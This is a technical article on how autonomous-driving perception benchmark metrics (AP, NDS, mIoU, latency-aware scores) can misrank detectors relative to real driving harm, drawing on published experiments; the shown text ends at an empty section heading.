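# Perception benchmark scores and real harm in driving systems

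## How driving systems perceive and how benchmarks score them

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle based on data from its sensors, which are mostly cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). Perception software uses this data to identify nearby road users, estimate their positions and speeds, and determine which surfaces are road. Research groups compare perception models on benchmarks, which are collections of recorded drives in which human annotators have marked the objects. They rank the models by how well the output matches the annotations.

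Standard benchmark scores measure how closely a model's output matches annotations, which is different from how safely a car drives. They deduct about the same for missing a car in a distant car park as for missing one that is braking directly ahead. The evidence is mixed on whether, and how badly, this makes the rankings misleading about danger. Weighing that evidence requires knowing how a perception error can lead to a collision and exactly what the scores count.

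### From a sensor frame to the brakes

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1,000 labelled scenes from Boston and Singapore. The lidar on the cars that recorded it turns 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, or at most 70,000 points per turn. Each point has a position, but nothing yet identifies it as part of a car, a pedestrian or a wall.

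Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a pipeline for the CARLA driving simulator. A detector, which is a neural network, converts 3D points from the sensor into boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence value. The pipeline drops boxes with a confidence below 0.3. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so that one car keeps one identity, and estimates the car's speed from the distance between its last two box centres. Once a track has lasted four consecutive frames, it goes to the planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed. The planner outputs a series of waypoints for the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose perception is being evaluated), and a controller turns them into steering and throttle commands. Many systems also have a prediction stage between tracking and planning,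 which forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists perception, prediction, planning and control as the classical sequence.

The stages after detection amplify some errors and absorb others. If a box centre jumps by half a metre between two frames a twentieth of a second apart, a speed estimate of this kind is off by 10 metres per second, so a parked car can reach the planner as one driving at 36 km/h. The four-frame rule, however, filters out a phantom object that lasts a single frame. A score computed on the detector's output measures neither effect, because both occur later.

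Each module in such a pipeline has its own training objective. This makes the modules easy to test and replace, but a detector's score can improve without any benefit to the planner. To address this problem, developers of end-to-end systems train the whole path from sensors to driving output for the final driving task. In the narrowest version, a single network maps camera images to steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows that most current designs look quite different. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, still contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction stages, but its developers trained them with planning as the common goal.

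Perception scores can still apply to an end-to-end system if it produces outputs such as bounding boxes while the car drives. Some developers use detection only as an extra training signal and remove it afterwards, so a detection score doesn't measure anything the deployed system computes. Others keep object lists or maps of occupied space as an interface between stages, and these can still be scored. Guan and colleagues also point out that when a jointly trained model fails, engineers may find it harder to trace the failure to a component than in a modular pipeline.

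### Counting hits and misses

A detection benchmark compares predicted boxes with labelled ones, so it needs a rule for matching predictions to objects. The usual rule relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that a predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total they cover together. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for a perfect fit. KITTI, a 2012 benchmark recorded in and around Karlsruhe, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists (KITTI, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*).

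A prediction that meets the requirement is a true positive (TP). One that matches no real object is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on an object that already has one. A real object without a matching prediction is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow from the counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, recall the share of the real objects that it found. Both depend on the confidence cut-off. A strict cut-off keeps few boxes, mostly good ones, and a lax cut-off finds more objects at the price of more phantoms. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by running through all cut-offs. Take a scene with four cars and a detector that outputs five boxes, and admit the boxes one at a time, most confident first:

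| Boxes admitted | Latest box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real car | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | real car | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | nothing there | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | real car | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | nothing there | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve that these pairs trace. The usual convention assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Precision is therefore 1.00 over the first half of the recall axis, 0.75 over the next quarter, and zero over the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is 0.50 + 0.19 + 0, or about 0.69, and it would be the same whichever of the four cars the detector missed. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes.

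Benchmarks use some crude filters for relevance. In its main ranking, KITTI leaves out objects less than 25 pixels high in the image, which removes many distant objects, and nuScenes counts only objects within a set distance for each class. Within those limits, every object of a class counts equally. Models' scores can also be close. On KITTI's leaderboard for detecting cars in camera images, a network from 2025 leads with an AP of 98.06%, and the entry in hundredth place has 94.77%.

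### Overlap or distance

In *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun took AP and overlap matching, measured by IoU, for KITTI's image benchmark from PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising everyday objects in photographs. Overlap was the natural measure of fit because a flat picture gives no distances in metres. KITTI's three-dimensional and bird's-eye-view benchmarks kept it, according to the *Object Detection Evaluation* page.

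In three dimensions, the IoU rule penalizes position errors more heavily for small objects. If a predicted box has exactly the right size and heading but is shifted along its length, a 4.5 m car stays above 70% IoU for shifts up to 0.79 m. A pedestrian whose box is 0.6 m long drops below 50% after 0.2 m. At 0.6 m the boxes no longer overlap, so the detector gets the same credit as if it had missed the pedestrian.

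For this reason Caesar and colleagues match boxes in nuScenes by the distance between their centres on the ground plane, with the same tolerance for a pedestrian as for a lorry. They compute AP at four tolerances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and average the results. They also wanted to measure separately whether the detector had found the object and how well it had described it, whereas IoU mixes errors of position, size and heading in one number. Under IoU matching, the camera-based detectors could not be ranked on pedestrians and bicycles because their AP was zero for both, whereas centre distance put one of them, MonoDIS, clearly ahead. On bicycles MonoDIS even beat both lidar-based detectors in the comparison, since a bicycle's thin frame returns few laser pulses.

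Matching by centre distance is lenient, because at the 4 m tolerance a car that the detector places one lane over still counts as detected.

Neither rule accounts for the direction of a position error. For example, suppose a 4.5 m long car is standing ahead of the ego vehicle, and the predicted box is the right size but 0.5 m off along the car's length. The two boxes share 4.0 m and together cover 5.0 m, so the IoU is 4.0/5.0 = 0.80, comfortably above KITTI's requirement. The IoU and the 0.5 m centre distance are the same whether the box is shifted toward the ego vehicle or away from it. But if the true gap is 10 m, a shift toward the ego vehicle gives the planner a gap of 9.5 m, while a shift away gives it 10.5 m, including half a metre that the other car occupies.

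### One number for several errors

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with the quality of the boxes that did find their object. For every match within 2 m, Caesar and colleagues measure five errors: position in metres, size as 1 − IoU after they have aligned the two boxes, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes (whether a person sits or stands, for instance) as the share of wrong answers. They average each error over the classes, and with *e₁* to *e₅* for the five averages the score is

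$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_k)\big)\Big]$$

Half of the score thus comes from finding objects and a tenth from each kind of precision in describing them. Two detectors from 2019 show the effect:

| Detector | mAP | Position (m) | Size | Heading (rad) | Velocity (m/s) | Attributes | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (lidar) | 30.5% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 45.3% |
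| MonoDIS (camera) | 30.4% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.13 | 38.4% |

PointPillars and MonoDIS tie on mAP, but PointPillars scores seven points higher on NDS, mostly because of velocity, which a single camera image does not contain. NDS caps every error at 1, so MonoDIS gets no credit for velocity with an error of 1.55 m/s and would score the same with an error of 15 m/s. The tie in mAP also hides how differently the two detectors fail. PointPillars had much higher AP on cars (68.4% against 47.8%) and pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%), but only 1.1% on bicycles, against 24.5% for MonoDIS. A city with many cyclists would have reason to care more about the bicycle scores than about the average.

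Detection scores also treat each frame separately. In the nuScenes tracking benchmark, Caesar and colleagues therefore added measures of how long an object is in view before it is first detected and how long the longest gap in its track lasts. They reasoned that many brief dropouts may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. Of the three detectors they tried, MonoDIS had the most interrupted tracks and a much lower overall tracking score than the best (4.5% against 17.9%), but it had the shortest gaps.

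Other perception tasks have no boxes. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person, and occupancy prediction does the same for voxels, the small cubes into which it divides the space around the vehicle. There IoU compares sets of pixels or voxels:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

If people cover 100 pixels and a model labels 80 of them as people, but also labels 20 pixels of pavement as people, the IoU for that class is 80/(80+20+20), or 0.67. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average across classes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which introduced a standard set of street images, adds up the pixels over the whole test set before dividing. It also notes that this measure is biased toward objects that cover a large image area.

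### Recorded drives and simulated ones

All the scores so far come from open-loop evaluation, in which the model processes recorded data and its output doesn't affect what happens next. If a detector misses a braking car in one frame, the next frame still shows what the recording vehicle captured, with a human driver who did brake. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives the vehicle. *Perception in Plan* (2025) describes this as simulating the full feedback loop, from sensor input to the execution of control commands. If the detector misses the braking car here, the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the car is closer in the next frame. Planners can also be tested either way, and an open-loop test compares the planned path with the path the human driver took in the recording.

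Guan and colleagues compare open-loop and closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests are repeatable and need little computing, but they cannot show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests can, but they need a lot of computing, and their results are affected by differences between the simulator and the road and by random variation between runs. Some benchmarks combine features of both. NAVSIM, for example, evaluates plans on real sensor recordings in a brief simulation where other road users do not react to the ego vehicle.

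CARLA's Driving Score is the closed-loop measure that recurs most in what follows. It multiplies the percentage of the route that the vehicle completes by a penalty factor for infractions. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* the factor for a route is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where *nⱼ* is the number of infractions of one type and *cⱼ* its coefficient: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A vehicle that completes its route and hits one pedestrian on the way scores 100 × 1/2 = 50. A vehicle that drives faultlessly and gets stuck halfway also scores 50.

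CARLA introduced the present formula in March 2025. Under its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction instead multiplied the score by a fixed factor, 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. CARLA made the change because participants had begun to exploit penalties of this kind by searching for the best moment to stop. For example, a system that would hit four vehicles, evenly spread over a full route, would have scored 13 under the multiplied penalties if it finished and 18 if it stopped halfway, after two collisions. Under the present formula, it would score 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping halfway. CARLA advises against comparing scores from before and after the change. Results from before 2025, which include most of the studies that test perception scores against simulated driving, use the multiplied penalties.

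### What counts as an outcome

Claims about whether a perception score reflects danger refer to four levels of outcome, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

The mildest effect of a perception error is a changed plan, in which the planner chooses a different path or speed for the predicted objects than it would for the true ones. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) measures such changes on recorded drives. Many are harmless, such as passing a parked van with slightly more room. Whether a plan leads to a collision in simulation depends on the planner, how the simulated traffic behaves and how often the test routes produce a tight situation. Whether a crash happens on the road also depends on other people, since another driver may swerve in time or a person behind the wheel may take over. Many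 crashes also happen to vehicles whose perception worked perfectly. Whether a crash causes an injury depends on the speed of the impact and on who or what the vehicle hits. The Driving Score accounts for the type of collision but not its speed, so hitting a pedestrian at walking pace incurs the same penalty as hitting one at 50 km/h.

A metric can therefore correlate closely with changes in a system's driving plans and still predict collisions poorly. A drop in simulated collisions also does not measure injuries.

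The public cares about injuries, but they are the hardest of the four to use for ranking models. Philion and colleagues explain that as driving systems improve, testers need more miles to see enough failures to compare, and that no two drives on a public road present the same situations, so two detectors never face the same test. A simulator can repeat a situation exactly, but it is slow and gives a biased estimate of performance on the road. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute offline scores, meaning scores on recorded data, and three days on one graphics card to drive a single model through their simulated routes. At those rates, a laboratory with one card would need 150 days to compare fifty variants of a detector in simulation and a little over three hours to compare them by offline scores.

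## Why detectors with equal scores can differ in danger

The argument that scores such as AP and NDS misrank perception models by danger rests on four claims:

1. Some perception errors make a car drive dangerously, and others make no difference to how it drives.
2. The score deducts about the same for both.
3. Competing models make harmful and harmless errors in different proportions.
4. The tracker, the planner and the rest of the system do not even out the difference.

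If all four claims hold, ranking detectors by score can give a different order than ranking them by harm. The first two claims are easy to demonstrate. The other two depend on how real detectors and driving systems behave, and there are serious objections to both.

### A parked car and a braking car

In the four-car scene from the AP example, two detectors could both produce the sequence of hits and false alarms shown in the table. Each would find three of the four cars, with a recall of 0.75 and an AP of 0.69. But detector A might miss a car parked 50 m away in another lane, while detector B misses a car that is 10 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and has just begun to brake.

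Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 m behind another car, both are travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s), and both brake at 6 m/s². Their braking distances are equal, so the final gap is 10 m minus the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake. With detector A, it starts braking after half a second, and 5 m remain. If detector B misses the car for a second longer, the ego vehicle hits it at about 28 km/h. Detector A's failure to detect the parked car has no effect because the ego vehicle never goes near it.

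mAP gives some misses more weight than others because it averages over classes. If a test set has 1,000 cars and 10 bicycles, a missed bicycle lowers recall for its class by 10 percentage points, and a missed car by 0.1. But these weights depend only on how common a class is in the data, not on where the object is or what the ego vehicle is about to do.

Errors also differ in the kind of harm they cause. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with distance or speed errors that make a scene look safer than it is, because both can keep a car from braking when it should. Phantom objects and distance or speed errors that make a scene look more dangerous than it is can cause unwanted braking.

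Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, tested how the direction of position errors affects a planner. They used nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded traffic, and added errors to the true positions of all objects. With perfect perception, the planner scored 0.928 out of 1. When they moved every object within 20 m of the ego vehicle 0.6 m farther away, the score fell to 0.858. When they moved the same objects 0.6 m closer, it rose to 0.935 because the measures of collision risk improved. The detection scores were almost identical, at 83.3 and 83.2 mAP. The same shifts to objects beyond 20 m hardly affected the planning score. Turning every box by 7.5 degrees cut the planning score to 0.854 but left mAP at 100, because matching by centre distance ignores heading.

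This experiment strongly supports the first two claims. It provides little evidence for the third, because no real detector shifts every nearby box the same way.

### Are better detectors better at everything?

The total harm from a detector's errors is the number of errors times the average harm per error. A detector that makes fewer errors than another therefore does more harm only if the higher average harm outweighs the lower count. For example, if a detector makes 10% fewer errors but they are 20% more harmful on average, it does 8% more harm in total (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). This can't happen if its errors are a subset of the other detector's, however those errors are weighted. It also can't happen if harmful errors make up the same share of every detector's errors.

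That is the main objection to the third claim, and it is plausible because a stronger network trained on more data may well improve on both near and far objects. Reversals should then be rare between models with very different scores and more likely between models with similar scores, such as neighbours on a leaderboard.

Detectors that use different sensors make different errors. PointPillars and MonoDIS, for example, tied on mAP but had very different results on bicycles. Cong and Luong (2026) provide a harder test in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* by comparing detectors of the same kind. They ran one camera-based detector on images at 320 and 640 pixels and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. They then calculated a braking loss, which penalizes braking too little for the true scene, braking unnecessarily, and changing commands.

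The higher resolution changed the loss on only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames, so most differences between the two outputs did not affect this controller. The loss got worse on 40% of those frames. Swapping one detector for another with nearly equal recall worsened the loss on about half of the affected frames, 45.5% in one pair and 52.4% in another. Even three clear upgrades worsened the loss on 41% to 44% of the affected frames.

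This was mostly because, at higher resolution, the detector found objects it had missed but also reported more objects that weren't there (phantoms). In a version of the test that gave correctly detected objects their true positions, the controller reacted to a new phantom in 76% of the frames that got worse.

So the better detector's errors are not a subset of the weaker one's. Misranking is therefore possible, but whether it happens depends on the total braking loss, which is less clear. The higher resolution reduced that loss by 16% over the 3,376 frames and by 52% on KITTI, so the better detector led to better braking in both cases. On all 850 nuScenes scenes with public labels, the reduction was 1%, with a 95% interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction.

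To test this objection, researchers would need to rank many detectors twice, once on all objects and once on only those the ego vehicle must react to. If the two rankings agree, the objection holds and the ordinary score is good enough for choosing a model. The closest evidence to such a test is the correlation between AP and simulated collisions, which a later section covers.

### What trackers and planners absorb

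The objection to the fourth claim is that a driving system does not act on single frames. A tracker can keep estimating a known car's position through a short gap in detection, and a planner that revises its path several times a second has little time to follow a bad path.

Simulations partly support this. In car-following tests, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than how often the detector found the car ahead. Even with a low chance of detection in each frame, the ego vehicle could avoid a crash if the gaps were short enough.

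Longer gaps can lead to collisions. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated highway, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The four-frame rule in Schreier and colleagues' pipeline could therefore make a gap longer. A tracker also cannot help with an object that the detector has not yet found, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

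*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) used generated scenes to test the whole of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Of 1,200 simulated rounds, 11 ended badly, eight of them in collisions. In one, Apollo never detected a deer. In others, it missed a pedestrian at close range, or detected one but braked too late.

Cong and Luong also tested whether simple filtering would remove the harm from a better detector's new errors. Requiring detections to persist for three frames changed the share of worsened frames by at most 6.8 percentage points. Their braking results, however, cover one decision at a time. They also let a planner drive on for eight seconds in simulation. In the 70 cases where the resolution affected the planner's safety, the single-frame result predicted the direction of the effect 57% of the time, and the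 interval (40.5% to 73.2%) includes the 50% expected by chance.

The decisive experiment would replay two detectors' actual errors through the same tracker and planner in closed loop, to test whether the detector with more dangerous misses also causes more collisions. Existing evidence suggests that the answer depends heavily on how long the misses last, which AP does not measure.

### The delay before a first detection

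A detector that finds an object only in the second half of the time it is in view gets the same mAP as one that finds it in every other frame. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) use this example in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* to show that AP doesn't measure detection delay. If a pedestrian is in view for two seconds, the first detector takes one second to report them, and the second takes at most one frame.

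Mao and colleagues proposed average delay, which measures how many frames pass between an object's appearance and its first detection. It does not include the time the computer takes to process each frame. A detector that filled the image with boxes would have a short delay, so the metric has to control for false alarms. An earlier version, in *CaTDet* (2018), compared detectors at equal precision. But precision also rises when a detector becomes more confident about objects that have long been in view. The detector can then reach the same precision with a lower confidence threshold, which shortens its measured delay even if it is no better in the early frames. Mao and colleagues instead fix the number of false positives per real object.

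Let *D̄ᵣ* be the mean delay when the detector makes *r* false positives per real object, with each delay capped at 30 frames. If a detector had the same chance *p* of finding an object in every frame, its expected delay would be 1/*p* − 1 frames. A mean delay of *D̄ᵣ* thus corresponds to a chance of 1/(*D̄ᵣ* + 1) per frame. The metric averages this chance over six values of *r* between 0.1 and 3.2, then converts the average back into frames:

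$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{6}\sum_r \frac{1}{\bar{D}_r+1}} - 1$$

This gives short delays more influence. Going from no delay to one frame halves the chance per frame, while going from 14 frames to 15 barely changes it.

A test of the delay metric used 120 clips from a general video collection, with 666 objects. Deleting the first five detections of every object lowered mAP only from 0.64 to 0.63 but raised the average delay from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Flow-guided feature aggregation, an existing method that combines information from several frames, raised mAP from 0.642 to 0.675. It also raised the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because the detector's confidence in a new object built up slowly.

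The second detector has a higher mAP but a longer delay. The extra delay is only 1.2 frames, or 0.04 seconds at 30 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre in that time. The clips also include animals and boats, so they are weak evidence of how often such a delay would matter in traffic.

### Boxes that jump between frames

Even after the first detection, a box can flicker or jump, which throws off the tracker's speed estimates. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed the Stability Index to measure this. It compares two predictions of the same object half a second apart, after removing the object's own motion:

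$$\text{SI} = \text{SI}_c \times \frac{\text{SI}_l + \text{SI}_e + \text{SI}_h}{3}$$

SI*c* falls as the change in confidence between the two frames grows. The other three terms are IoU values for the two boxes when they differ only in position, only in size or only in heading. The index is 1 if the prediction is perfectly steady, even if it is wrong, so a detector that always places a car one metre too far forward is not penalised for that error.

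Wang and colleagues compared 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset and reported "no evident correlation" between stability and accuracy, which they measured by an mAP that also accounts for heading. TransFusion, the only one of the 11 that uses cameras as well as lidar, was the most accurate on vehicles but only seventh in stability. Yet the two rankings for vehicles agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement), or 0.88 without TransFusion. These correlations fit the objection that better detectors tend to be better at everything, at least among detectors that use the same sensors.

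Developers can also train for stability directly. When Wang and colleagues penalized inconsistent predictions during training, the stability of one detector, CenterPoint, rose from 80.5% to 86.0%, while its accuracy rose by less than one point. They did not test whether steadier boxes lead to safer driving, and they note that a good tracker hides much of the instability.

### A world that moves during computation

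Standard benchmarks such as nuScenes also do not measure latency, the time a detector takes to process a frame (*SPARK*, 2026). A detector that takes one second per frame can therefore rank first, even though a car crossing at 10 m/s will have moved 10 m from its reported position by the time the detector reports it.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, devised an evaluation that includes this error. Whenever a new frame arrives, they compare the true state of the scene at that moment with the latest output that the detector has finished. If *yᵢ* is the truth at time *tᵢ*, and the detector finishes its output *ŷⱼ* at time *sⱼ*, the evaluation uses the pairs

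$$\big(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}\big), \qquad \varphi(t) = \arg\max_j \{\, s_j : s_j < t \,\}$$

and calculates AP from them as usual. An output from a detector that needs 0.7 seconds is 0.7 seconds old when it arrives, and nearly 1.4 seconds old when the next one replaces it.

The test used driving videos labelled at 30 frames a second. An accurate detector that took 0.7 seconds per frame had an AP of 38.0 in the usual evaluation and 6.2 in the streaming one. A detector fast enough to process every frame scored only 6.0 in the streaming evaluation, because it was too inaccurate. The best single detector, at 57 milliseconds per frame, reached 12.0. Scheduling raised this to 13.0, partly by having the detector wait for a new frame when the current one was about to become outdated. Extrapolating the motion of each box raised it to 16.7, and with extrapolation in place, a slower, more accurate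 setting raised it to 17.8. Even with unlimited simulated computing power, the best result was 20.3.

Those figures come from a graphics card released in 2017, and faster hardware shrinks the problem. According to *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a detector that finishes before the next frame arrives only has to predict one frame ahead. But computers in vehicles are often slower than those in laboratories. *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a streaming test on nuScenes in which the detector StreamPETR had an mAP of 39.1% on a desktop graphics card and 29.9% on an embedded computer. The hardware also changed which detector ranked higher. BEVFormer beat BEVDet by 31.0% to 28.9% on the desktop card but lost by 7.4% to 25.4% on an older, slower one.

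Tanaka and colleagues found a similar reversal with their latency-aware mAP, which compares objects and predictions at the moment the computation ends. They tested the same detectors on one graphics card with ordinary software (PyTorch) and with software optimized for speed (TensorRT):

| Detector | Usual mAP | Latency, ordinary | Latency-aware mAP | Latency, optimized | Latency-aware mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
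| BEVFusion | 68.4 | 119 ms | 49.2 | 20 ms | 68.0 |
| TransFusion-L | 64.3 | 80 ms | 53.6 | 9 ms | 64.3 |
| CenterPoint | 56.3 | 80 ms | 46.7 | 10 ms | 56.2 |

BEVFusion leads TransFusion-L on the usual mAP, but when latency is counted, it falls behind with ordinary software and regains its lead with optimized software. The usual mAP can therefore rank these two models correctly for one car and wrongly for another. A latency-aware score depends on the hardware and software as well as the model, so it is more relevant to a particular vehicle but harder to publish as a general ranking.

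### What latency costs in driving

Estimates of how much delay a driving system can tolerate vary widely. In Tanaka and colleagues' nuPlan tests, delaying perception by 500 ms lowered the planning score only from 0.928 to 0.898. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a much larger effect in CARLA, where an end-to-end system's Driving Score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 ms to 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with one second. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports even lower tolerance. At least 91% of runs completed the route with delays of up to 100 ms, but at most 8% did with 200 ms, and between 83% and 100% ended in collisions.

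The experiments delayed different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Tanaka and colleagues delayed the information about other objects. In *SWIFT*, the steering and speed commands arrived late, and the system also made fewer decisions per second. A planner with slightly old information about other cars can still keep the car in its lane, but late steering commands can take a car off the road even when no other vehicle is nearby. A delay in detection alone may therefore do less damage than the CARLA results suggest.

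Average latency can hide occasional slow frames. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) found that the consistency of latency from frame to frame also affected closed-loop driving, and that UniAD had a long tail of slow frames. *MLPerf Automotive*, an industry benchmark (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), accounts for slow frames by rating driving hardware on the latency that 99.9% of its responses stay within. The hardware must also retain at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy, or 99.9% for some tasks. However, the benchmark compares computers running a given model, not the models themselves.

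A planner can miss its deadline on a real vehicle even when the model itself runs fast enough. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested six planners on a vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The highest-scoring model, DriveVA, ran within the deadline, but receiving the images and sending out the plan brought its median total time to 1.5 seconds, and every plan was late.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) makes latency part of the task. Four general-purpose AI models each tried to drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones at low speed, and the car could keep moving while a model computed its next command. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. A common cause of failure was acting on outdated camera images.

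## Where mean IoU misleads in segmentation and occupancy prediction

Segmentation and occupancy models label pixels or voxels instead of drawing boxes, and benchmarks rank them by mean IoU (mIoU). Like AP, mIoU does not account for what the car is about to do. But it weights errors differently from AP, and an occupancy model can score higher by predicting surfaces thicker than they are.

### Rare classes and large objects

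*UnsOcc* (2026) reports that in recordings from an open-pit mine, drivable surface fills 73.99% of the labelled space and pedestrians fill 0.007%. Because mIoU weights all 11 classes equally, one pedestrian voxel counts about 10,000 times as much as one voxel of drivable surface. If all voxels counted equally, a model could miss every pedestrian and its score would barely drop. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) defends mIoU because rare classes fill few voxels but matter a great deal for navigation and planning.

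Although mIoU weights every class equally, a model can raise its score without finding people. CGFormer, one of the models in the mine comparison, had an IoU of 61% on drivable surface, 0% on pedestrians and an mIoU of 15.7%. Its developers could add one point to that average by raising pedestrians from 0% to 11%, or by raising drivable surface from 61% to 72%. The weight given to a type of object also depends on how many classes the benchmark splits it into. The mine dataset has separate classes for trucks, wide-bodied trucks, cars, excavators and other machinery, so vehicles and machines make up five of the eleven classes and pedestrians only one.

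Within a class, every pixel counts equally toward IoU. A pedestrian 10 m from the camera covers about 25 times as many pixels as one at 50 m, so missing the near one lowers the score as much as missing 25 distant ones. This weighting is sensible for a slow car in a city, and AP has no equivalent. But it depends only on size in the image, so a person 10 m away behind a fence counts as much as one 10 m ahead in the lane. Occupancy scores don't even give near objects more weight, because a person fills roughly the same number of voxels at any distance.

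Individual errors also have little effect on the overall score. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people of equal size and a model misses only the one who steps into the road. IoU for people falls by 0.1 percentage points, and mean IoU over 19 classes falls by about 0.005 percentage points.

Weighting by area underrates thin obstacles the most. A tree trunk 60 pixels wide counts as much as 15 equally tall trunks 4 pixels wide, though a car can't drive through any of them. Metzger, Mortimer and Wuensche met this problem with a vehicle that drives on forest tracks. In *A Fine-Grained Dataset and its Efficient Semantic Segmentation for Unstructured Driving Scenarios* (2021), they added a boundary score, which applies the IoU formula only to pixels along the edges of each class. An edge pixel *d* pixels from the matching region gets a credit of 1 − (*d*/*θ*)², which falls to zero at a tolerance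 *θ* of 5 to 12 pixels, depending on the image resolution.

### A wall in the wrong place

Occupancy prediction has a further problem with its labels. Researchers usually build them from lidar scans, and lidar doesn't reach the space behind a surface. The labels mark these unscanned voxels as free, so a model that correctly fills in the far side of a car would lose points. Occ3D, a widely used occupancy benchmark, therefore uses a visibility mask to score only the voxels that the cameras can observe.

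Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction*, show how the mask distorts mIoU. Take a wall that is one voxel thick. A model predicts a wall at roughly the right distance and also fills everything behind it. The mask hides whatever lies behind the true wall, so the extra voxels there cost nothing. If the predicted wall starts one voxel too near, the score counts one false voxel and one correct one, which gives an IoU of 1/2. If it starts one voxel too far, the true wall is missed and the IoU is 0. A model that predicts a thin wall gets 0 for either error:

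| Start of the predicted wall | IoU, thick prediction | IoU, thin prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One voxel too far | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| One voxel too near | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two voxels too near | 1/3 | 0 |

When the distance to a wall is uncertain, a model therefore scores best by filling every voxel from the nearest likely position backwards. Suppose the wall is equally likely to be in any of three neighbouring voxels. Over three cases, one for each position, a model that always predicts a thin wall in the middle voxel gets one voxel right, misses two and reports one false voxel, for an IoU of 1/4. A model that fills everything from the nearest position backwards finds the wall all three times and reports three false voxels in front of it, for an IoU of 3/6. This doubles the score without using any more information about where the wall is.

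Models learn to fill hidden space when developers apply the mask in training as well as in scoring, because training then no longer penalizes it. Liu and colleagues report that dense occupancy models gained 5 to 15 points of mIoU this way. BEVFormer rose from 23.7 to 39.2, and FB-Occ, which had won a 2023 occupancy challenge, rose from 27.9 to 39.1.

The inflated score does not necessarily mean that the car is more dangerous. The thick-surface error places obstacles too near. In the nuPlan experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, moving nearby objects closer did not hurt the planning score, but moving them farther away did. A planner might still brake unnecessarily or treat a usable gap behind a parked van as blocked. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with the labels but did not use the predictions for driving.

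### Scoring the first surface a ray hits

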